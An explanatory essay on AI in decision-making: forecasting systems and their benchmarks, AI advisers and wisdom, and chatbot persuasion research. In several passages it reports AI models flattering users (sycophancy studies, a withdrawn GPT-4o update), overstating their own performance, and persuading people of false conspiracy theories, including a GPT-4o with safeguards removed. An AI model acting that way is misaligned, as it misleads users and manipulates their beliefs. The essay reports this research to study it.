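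Grokipedia's articles may also end up in later models' training data, as Wikipedia's did when they made up about 3% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Nobody has yet shown that errors from Grokipedia have entered a model this way. There is some evidence that Grokipedia affects Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe research by Leung and Strumpf on 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later got more readers and more human edits.

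A chatbot that finds the same date on Wikipedia and Grokipedia may count them as two independent sources, even though most of Grokipedia's launch articles were adapted from Wikipedia's. Following Grokipedia's citations would seldom reveal the copying, because only about one in 100,000 led to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

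## Making and using forecasts

An encyclopedia can record how much tooth decay a town has had, but the council also has to estimate how much it will have after the vote. In mid-2025, forecasting programs built on language models were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. By the end of 2026, the best programs were about as accurate as those forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers have tested the programs much less on longer-term conditional questions, which are the kind a council usually asks.

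### How an AI forecaster works

Forecasting starts with a question precise enough to have one answer. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a vague question, whether 2027 will be "especially hot", with a precise one, whether NASA's data will rank it as the warmest year on record. The council could replace "Will children's teeth get worse?" with "Will the county's 2031 dental survey find at least 20% more five-year-olds with tooth decay than the 2026 survey did?"

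The program then looks for a base rate. If decay rose by that much in 6 of 20 comparable towns that stopped fluoridating, the forecast starts at 30%.

The next step is to search for news that makes this town different from the others. The top system on ForecastBench, a widely used public test, comes from the British start-up Cassi. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

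Metaculus uses a much simpler method for its own bots. It gives the model a prompt of about thirty lines, with instructions to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the site's spring 2026 tournament resolved no.

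The model's answer varies from run to run, so Metaculus runs the prompt five times and combines the results. If the five answers are 22%, 25%, 28%, 30% and 70%, the median is 28%, but the 70% answer raises the average to 35%.

The last step corrects known biases. If a program's past forecasts of 80% came true only 70% of the time, its developer can lower the next 80% forecast to 70%. Metaculus's *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots in its tournaments make such adjustments and also keep their forecasts between a minimum and a maximum. The winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the other bots, but no search provider was consistently better than the rest.

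### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score from the replication contest can cover several forecasts by averaging the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a program gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.14. The score is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

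*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. If a third of the questions in a set resolve yes, a program that answers 33% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score would be about 0.22.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a score on one set of questions means little next to a score on another. Metaculus therefore compares bots with people on the same questions, using a head-to-head score:

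score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / people's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 57% and the people gave it 70%, the bots score about −20. Overconfidence can lower the score sharply. A bot that gives 0.1% to something that happens, when people gave it 10%, scores about −460, which is why bot makers cap how extreme their bots' probabilities can be.

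### How AI compares with people

In 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than a constant forecast of 50%. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that a year later, a combination of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. In early results on ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, while the best models scored 0.122 even when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions.

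Metaculus has repeatedly compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters who have strong records on the site. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into a typical case.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | Bots' probability for the true outcome if the pros gave it 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
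| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In the two 2026 seasons, the difference between the pros and the bots was too small to distinguish from chance. They may still not be tied, because the spring result rests on 99 questions and the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +2. The pros had three days for each question and could confer. They did better than the bots on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and worse on numeric ones, though these subsets are small. All the questions resolved within a few months.

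Individual professional forecasters (pros) still have an edge over individual AI bots, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten pros beat every bot in the spring, and only four did in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Combining more bots helps only up to a point. The ten best bots together trailed the pros by 0.26, but all 274 together trailed by 12.08 because the weak ones dragged down the rest. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its pros by mid-2027.

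An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and two others came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The four-month season included questions on the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Finishing first in a field that large takes some luck, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so the matches against professional forecasters are better evidence.

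ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of question. Software generates *dataset questions* from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and *market questions* come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The overall accuracy of systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters.

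But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes superforecasters good. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it has planned a new round of human forecasts.

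Good Judgment's other objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's market questions in August and found that none of its 527 forecasters had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying a good price is a sensible way to get an accurate forecast, but a question about tooth decay in one town has no market price to copy. A council should therefore put more weight on a system's record on questions that had no market.

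### When the answer leaks into the test

Live questions take months to resolve, so developers also test their systems on past events, which is called *backtesting*. But a forecaster may already have the answer to a question about a past event. This problem is called *leakage*, and it can happen in several ways.

When a forecasting program is tested on past events, it may remember the outcome from training, or find it on a page that has the wrong date or was updated later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a tester in 2026 collects questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" and keeps only those that have already resolved, almost all of them will have resolved yes, because a "no" usually has to wait until 2030. A program that always answers yes would then score very well without any forecasting skill.

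*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study which found that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work reliably. It is better to compare the model's accuracy on events just before and just after its training data ends. A sharp drop suggests that the model was remembering the earlier events rather than predicting them.

The safest way to test a forecasting model is on live questions, because the answers don't exist yet. A developer can also test it on past questions, using an archive of pages saved on known dates to give it only the evidence available then. *Hindcast* (2026), for example, replays prediction markets. The model may still have learned the answers in training, so the cleanest test also needs a model trained only on older text. This is hard to ensure because, as Finnveden describes, documents are difficult to date.

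Even without leakage, a model with newer training data has an advantage on past questions. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, compared models whose training data ended between June 2025 and May 2026. It warns that the newer models knew more about recent news, which can make their research more targeted even if they don't know any outcomes. Some of the apparent progress between two models can therefore come from newer training data.

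### Probabilities that fit together

Testers can find some errors before the outcome is known. Suppose a program gives a 40% chance that the council ends fluoridation this year and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that it doesn't, for a total of 110%. A trader could sell the program two contracts at those prices, each paying $1 if its outcome happens. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the council does.

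Other checks work the same way. An event can't be more likely by June than by December, and "decay rises and the dental programme closes" can't be more likely than "decay rises". Paleka and colleagues built an automated set of such checks in 2025 and found that models with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. The checks are especially useful for questions that won't resolve for years. They can't prove a forecast right, because a program that always answers 50% to both "yes" and "no" passes the first check.

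### People forecasting with AI help

In a 2024 trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chatbot. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to reason like a superforecaster and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The first two groups were each about 23% more accurate than the control group.

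Surprisingly, bad advice helped as much as good advice. One unusual question affected this result, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 43% and the biased one by 28%. Some of the benefit may have come simply from having a specific number to argue with. A user could therefore correctly believe that a poor assistant had helped, without learning that a better one would have helped more.

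The study with the crowd of 925 people also tested whether human forecasts could improve the models' forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. A plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models were not giving the human forecast the right weight.

All these models are now old. Comparing people with and without AI was useful when AI was weaker than skilled forecasters. Now that the best systems match professionals, a trial should also test the AI alone, to find out whether the person still adds anything. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the "human" results in current contests may partly reflect help from AI.

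### Choosing the question and reading the reasons

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price a clerk can ask fifty questions, so the harder job is working out which answers could change the decision.

Suppose a council could spend $50,000 on supervised toothbrushing in schools, which would save $200,000 in dental treatment if decay rises and nothing if it doesn't. The scheme is worth buying if the chance of a rise is above 25%. Forecasts of 40% and 60% lead to the same decision, so paying to find out which is more accurate would be a waste. More research would be worthwhile if the forecast were 22%, close to the threshold.

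A policymaker also needs to be able to check the reasons behind a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system gives a 7% chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. Its first three reasons are that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the team trying to stop them expects to need at least five to seven years to reach the market, and that few people would bother with a daily spray for a mild illness. The fourth is that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a real fall might be impossible to confirm. The 7% therefore depends partly on whether a fall could be confirmed. A health official deciding whether to fund the project cares whether people get fewer colds, and should probably ask again without requiring confirmation.

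Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, makes such comparisons easier. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, with the AI systems' written reasons. These reasons still need testing, because models are poor at identifying what their own forecasts depend on. A user can test a reason by changing one assumption, such as the fate of the county's dental programme, and running the forecast again to see whether the number changes.

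### Forecasts with an "if"

The council wants to compare forecasts for stopping and continuing fluoridation. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, November 2026). Its experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a benchmark that should measure performance better.

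An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a council. Suppose a county has a 20% chance of a budget crisis and fluoridation has no effect on tooth decay.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the council stops fluoridating | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that decay rises, whatever the council does | 50% | 10% |

In most scenarios where the council stops, there is a crisis. The correct forecast is therefore a 37% chance that decay rises if the council stops and 12% if it continues. The crisis causes both the stopping and the rise in decay, but a councillor would naturally conclude from the forecast that stopping triples the risk.

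The remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with and without the crisis, and to do the same for other possible common causes. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which no human team would work through but a program could. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the approach in Freeciv, a free strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what that change caused.

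### Questions that nobody can score in time

Many important decisions depend on events decades away, and good forecasting results over four months may not carry over to them. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is one reason for doubt. One miss that Astral Codex Ten lists is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. The usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly may work badly when the rate is changing. Others reply that these misses should count as one large miss, because AI's abilities tend to advance together.

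Accuracy on near-term questions can show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust, but only if some forecasters are more accurate than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in its 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future.

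Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a trusted program gives a 60% chance that tooth decay will rise and the county responds by hiring dental nurses, decay may stay flat, and the useful warning will count against the program's record. Forethought thinks AI forecasters would have to be very trusted before this became a serious problem. Making the forecast conditional on the county doing nothing more reduces the problem, but then the forecast can't be scored if the county acts.

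The most promising way to test long-range forecasting is to use models trained only on old text. For example, a model trained on text up to 2000 could forecast 2025. But there is far less text from before 2000, so the model would probably be weaker than current models, and a forecasting method that works well for it might not work well for them.

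## Advising on hard decisions

Even a perfect forecast of tooth decay wouldn't settle how a council should vote on fluoridating its water. Some councillors want fewer fillings, others want residents to have a say over what goes into their water, and a few haven't worked out how much they care about either. An adviser needs knowledge to supply the studies, costs and probabilities, and wisdom to notice that the council hasn't agreed on its goals and to raise this before recommending anything.

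Many people already ask chatbots for advice on hard decisions. Training a model to give this advice well is difficult because most of the questions have no established correct answer.

### What wisdom adds to knowledge

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that people need wisdom for problems that analysis can't solve, and list seven features that put a problem in this class. The fluoride vote has at least three of them. Dental health and consent have no common scale. The benefit of fluoridated water changed as fluoride toothpaste spread, so old data may mislead. And nobody can list every consequence of the vote or give each a probability that isn't arbitrary. The other four features apply to problems that are chaotic, lie far outside anyone's experience, need more computation than anyone has, or involve a choice that will change what the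 chooser wants.

People handle such problems with rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and with stories about what would cause what. Simple rules often beat complex analysis when data are thin, because they ignore noise. But they also conflict. For example, "trust the experts" favours fluoridation, while "ask people before you treat them" counts against it. Even "when in doubt, do nothing" is unclear here, since it could mean keeping the current policy or not adding fluoride to the water.

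Johnson and colleagues therefore place the most emphasis on *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. It involves checking whether the information a rule needs is available, choosing between conflicting rules, and rejecting results that look absurd. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who shows wisdom by recognizing the limits of her knowledge and consulting a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better.

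Psychologists have several rival accounts of wisdom, and each would produce a different adviser.

| Account | What wisdom consists of | What it would ask of the council's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Balance theory | Using knowledge for the common good, balancing different people's interests over the short and long term | Weigh today's objectors against children who will need fillings in ten years |
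| Berlin model | Expertise in life's difficult matters, including how values and circumstances differ | Know how other towns decided and how this one differs |
| MORE life experience model | Resources such as openness and control of emotion, which people gain by reflecting on their lives | Have a life to reflect on |
| Three-dimensional model | A character that combines curiosity, compassion and self-questioning | Care about the residents |
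| Wise reasoning model | Admitting the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out other views and combining them | Find out what each side could accept |

A developer can check a model's written answer for the steps in the last account, but checking it for compassion or life experience is much harder. Aristotle would have sided with the accounts that include character. He held that practical wisdom requires good aims, and that someone skilled at reaching any aim is merely clever. On his view, a model that has learned to sound humble isn't wise, though its advice might still be useful.

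People disagree about whether AI should be wise. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, held a contest for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt explained that the world's direction depends on people's choices, and that people choose better with deep and wise advice. The contest drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Rudolf Laine won the top prize for arguing that much wisdom is the stored result of past experience, such as a custom that works although nobody remembers why. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, replied that people have to take such wisdom on faith, and that early advanced AI should instead give reasons a person can check.

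One of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, recommended reading Delaney as a counterweight to Laine. He argued that following an inherited practice is wise only if someone has checked that it still applies. Fluoridation is now an inherited practice, so the council has reason to want that check.

### Advisers that ask before they answer

If a council asks a chatbot "Should we stop fluoridating?", it will usually list arguments on both sides. Several designs would have it ask questions first. *Supporting AI-Augmented* (Castañeda et al., 2025) outlines goals for tools that help people with "deciding how to decide", which means choosing criteria before comparing options. The council's criteria might include tooth decay among children who never see a dentist, cost, and how easily a later council could reverse the decision. Agreeing on these early makes it harder for a councillor to pick whichever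 criterion favours the result she already wants.

Forethought describes a group of tools it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". One would prepare a briefing, as a chief of staff might. It would ask the user what matters to her, read the relevant emails and documents, look for similar past cases, work out who has a stake and how much power they hold, and search for weak points in each option. The user would get a short page of options and tradeoffs, with a confidence level for each point, and could change an assumption and run the analysis again. Another tool would act as a coach, letting the user do most of the talking, then asking a question, repeating something she said, or challenging her. The aim is to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want.

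A third tool, the "guardian angel", would watch a person's email and calendar and step in before a mistake, for example when a tired clerk is about to send a resident an angry reply. It is the hardest of these tools to make tolerable. Suppose one in 500 of the clerk's emails is a mistake, and the tool catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails. Over 500 emails, it would probably catch the one mistake but raise about 25 false alarms, so she would switch it off within a week.

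Forethought thinks basic versions of the briefing tool and the coach are feasible, since people already use chatbots in similar ways. It expects models to do well in standard situations but worse the more the right advice depends on details, which users often can't put into words. It adds that the people who would gain most, including leaders with fixed beliefs, may be the least willing to start using them.

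Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, two runners-up in the contest, want government advisers that answer the questions officials should have asked as well as the ones they did. In their plan, AI would first summarise experts' views, later guide the experts' discussions, and eventually contribute most of the discussion. By then, officials might have few independent experts left to check the AI against.

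### Overconfidence and flattery

An adviser has to recognise when a question is beyond its ability, and models have often done this badly. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025), had people and chatbots predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and identifying drawings, then estimate afterwards how they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but people adjusted their estimates after the task and the chatbots often didn't. On the drawings, Google's Gemini on average predicted a score of about 10 out of 20, got fewer than one right, and then estimated that it had scored about 14. Newer models are much better at recognising images, so that score is out of date, but Gemini's failure to notice how badly it had done is more worrying for anyone relying on a model's stated confidence.

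*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for it in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. The researchers then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better and trusted the model more.

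A related test, ELEPHANT, gave models each side's account of the same moral conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. A councillor can check for this by describing the fluoride dispute once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the advice changes with the side she takes, she shouldn't treat it as a judgement of the dispute.

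In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too agreeable. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trials with users looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and later ones may flatter less. But companies still have the same reason to please users, and praise for a model's advice is weak evidence that the advice is sound. When Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column, Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct, but nobody could check which advice was better.

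### The missing answer key

Whether consent matters more than children's dental health is a conceptual question, and developers usually have to train models on people's approval if they want advice on such questions. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy councillors instead of clarifying the question for them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned for years that AI's philosophical ability may fall behind its technical ability, which he also discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024), he compares philosophy with the malformed hands that image generators used to draw, since good examples of both were scarce in the training data. Hands are easier to fix because anyone can spot a six-fingered hand, developers can photograph more hands, and anatomy is well understood, while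 philosophy has none of these advantages. Dai later noted that the hands had become a lot better, which fits his explanation.

He expects several harms if philosophy lags behind technology. New technology could arrive faster than people work out how to use it well. Groups might use it to lock in their current values permanently, as a show of loyalty to a religion or ideology. And AI systems that have learned to persuade could offer bad philosophical arguments that people don't know how to resist.

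One reply to Dai is that philosophical skill will come along with general reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues this in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought. He points out that evolution selected people for general intelligence, and that their skill at questions like free will and the nature of time came as a by-product. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. His informal impression is that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. He also admits that reasoning may only make a model's beliefs consistent with one another, so a model that starts from bad intuitions could stay wrong.

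*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) gives another version of the reply. Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, holds that philosophy is a science like any other and advances through many small contributions. If so, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The essay's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter asked why, if philosophy is like other fields, people have formal theories of mathematics and scientific inference but nothing close for philosophy.

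In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that a very capable model will know how people reason about ethics but may not reason that way itself. Much of philosophy consists of extending a familiar idea to an unfamiliar case. Most people agree that a doctor needs consent to medicate a patient, and the council has to decide whether that rule covers a mineral in tap water. There may be no objectively correct extension, only the one that a particular group of people would endorse after reflection. Carlsmith adds that ethics is harder to check than forecasting, because forecasters can practise on short-range questions, while ethical questions never produce a result to learn from. The argument that better general reasoning will lead to better ethical advice is weakest here, since getting better at science wouldn't show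 a model whose way of extending the idea to follow.

### Training without an answer key

Some proposals try to extend human judgement to models that reason better than people. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a ladder in which philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and the best models then grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Two lines of models could also become equally skilled but reach opposite views. Small grading errors may grow from one generation to the next, as they can in self-play debates, although a debate opponent may expose mistakes the judge would miss.

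Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman that uses checkable questions to choose which model should answer uncheckable ones. Developers would train several models to reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions about particular cases. They would test the models on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to the one that did best. The weakness is that a model could be excellent at predicting tooth decay and still start from odd intuitions about consent.

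Records of expert judgement are a more ordinary source of training data. Forethought proposes recording how coaches and analysts handle each step of giving advice. Chris Leong, another prizewinner in the contest, compared ways of training a wise adviser and at first favoured training models to imitate people the developer considers wise. One judge wasn't convinced that imitation is the best method. Someone also has to decide who is wise, and a dentist and a civil liberties lawyer would probably choose different people.

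Gabriel Recchia's prizewinning essay suggests building datasets for narrower skills, such as spotting errors and recognising misleading statements. This looks like the most practical proposal, because a model's answers on these tasks can be checked. A tester can plant a false figure in the council's briefing and see whether the model finds it.

Johnson and colleagues would test wisdom by giving models detailed dilemmas and having raters score the reasoning against criteria chosen in advance. A model could learn to satisfy the criteria by adding "I may be wrong" to everything, so such a test should include easy questions where hesitation counts as a mistake. Forethought would also ask users what they think of the advice after they have had time to reflect. That should catch some flattery, although a sound decision can turn out badly by chance.

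AI can also help philosophers without settling their debates. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who entered the contest, proposed a map of the whole philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered. Another entrant, Maximilian Noichl, built a pilot version for the philosophy of AI. Clay and Ontiveros argue that such tools could affect philosophy as much as writing did, and that philosophers have some duty to help develop them.

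### Recommending or widening the options

A recommendation is most useful when users know what they want and can find out later whether the advice was good. If a council has already decided to spend $50,000 on supervised toothbrushing and wants to reach as many children as possible, it should ask the AI which scheme to buy, since a list of considerations would only slow it down. After a year, it can check the advice by counting the children the scheme reached.

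On the fluoride vote, an adviser that widens the options beyond yes or no would probably serve the council better, because people disagree about the goals, the decision binds those who oppose it, and nobody can check whether the answer is right. The adviser could ask objectors what they want and might learn that some would accept fluoride after a referendum, and that others would be satisfied with a public tap of unfluoridated water.

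Widening the list of options takes more of the user's time, and a busy councillor may simply choose the first one. The adviser can also steer her by what it leaves out and how it describes the rest. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", which are closely related to its angels but constrain or manipulate people's choices. Carlsmith singles out manipulation as the concept that models most need to apply as people would want, since a very capable adviser could influence its users in ways they don't understand.

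Asking the adviser to explain itself is only a partial check. Johnson and colleagues note that when people report their reasons, they may invent a plausible story afterwards, and a model's explanation may be no better. A councillor will learn more by asking another company's model for a list of options and looking for any that the first model omitted.

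## Whether reasoning tools can keep pace with AI persuasion

An adviser may steer a councillor by accident, but a campaign group can set up a chatbot to persuade residents that fluoride is harming their children, and supporters of fluoridation can set up their own. The effect on what residents believe depends on whether a model arguing for a true claim persuades people more than an equally good model arguing for a false one, and whether that gap grows as models improve. Finnveden of Forethought calls a gap in truth's favour *asymmetric persuasion*. The effect also depends on how many people each side talks to and how soon.

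### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models set up to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted ratings by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the change.

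Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

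Campaigners don't need the best models either. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. A 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time with other instructions. It was 3.5 points more persuasive than the 2024 version, but its claims were accurate about 13 percentage points less often. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims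 runs short of good ones.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and people in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

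| Persuader | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

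The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied to them.

When the researchers contacted people again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a separate test, AI increased the amount people gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence relative to a control group, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

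Chatbots can also shift voters' preferences. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which a short chat shifted people towards the candidate they liked less. The experiments took place in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025). In the US experiment, by Hause Lin and colleagues, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

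Other results are less dramatic. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign advert. Adverts hardly change how people vote. Most of these experiments also paid people to take part, whereas a resident can close an unwanted message about fluoride. A campaign would therefore probably have smaller effects than the experiments found.

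### Does truth have an advantage?

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported encouraging results. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for three rounds. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. But the model argued only against the theories, so the study couldn't show whether the same method would persuade people of a falsehood as effectively.

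*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far each model moved belief in the direction it was arguing, in points on a 100-point scale.

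| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The three newest models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, both when raising belief and when lowering it, though they talked to different participants. They were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

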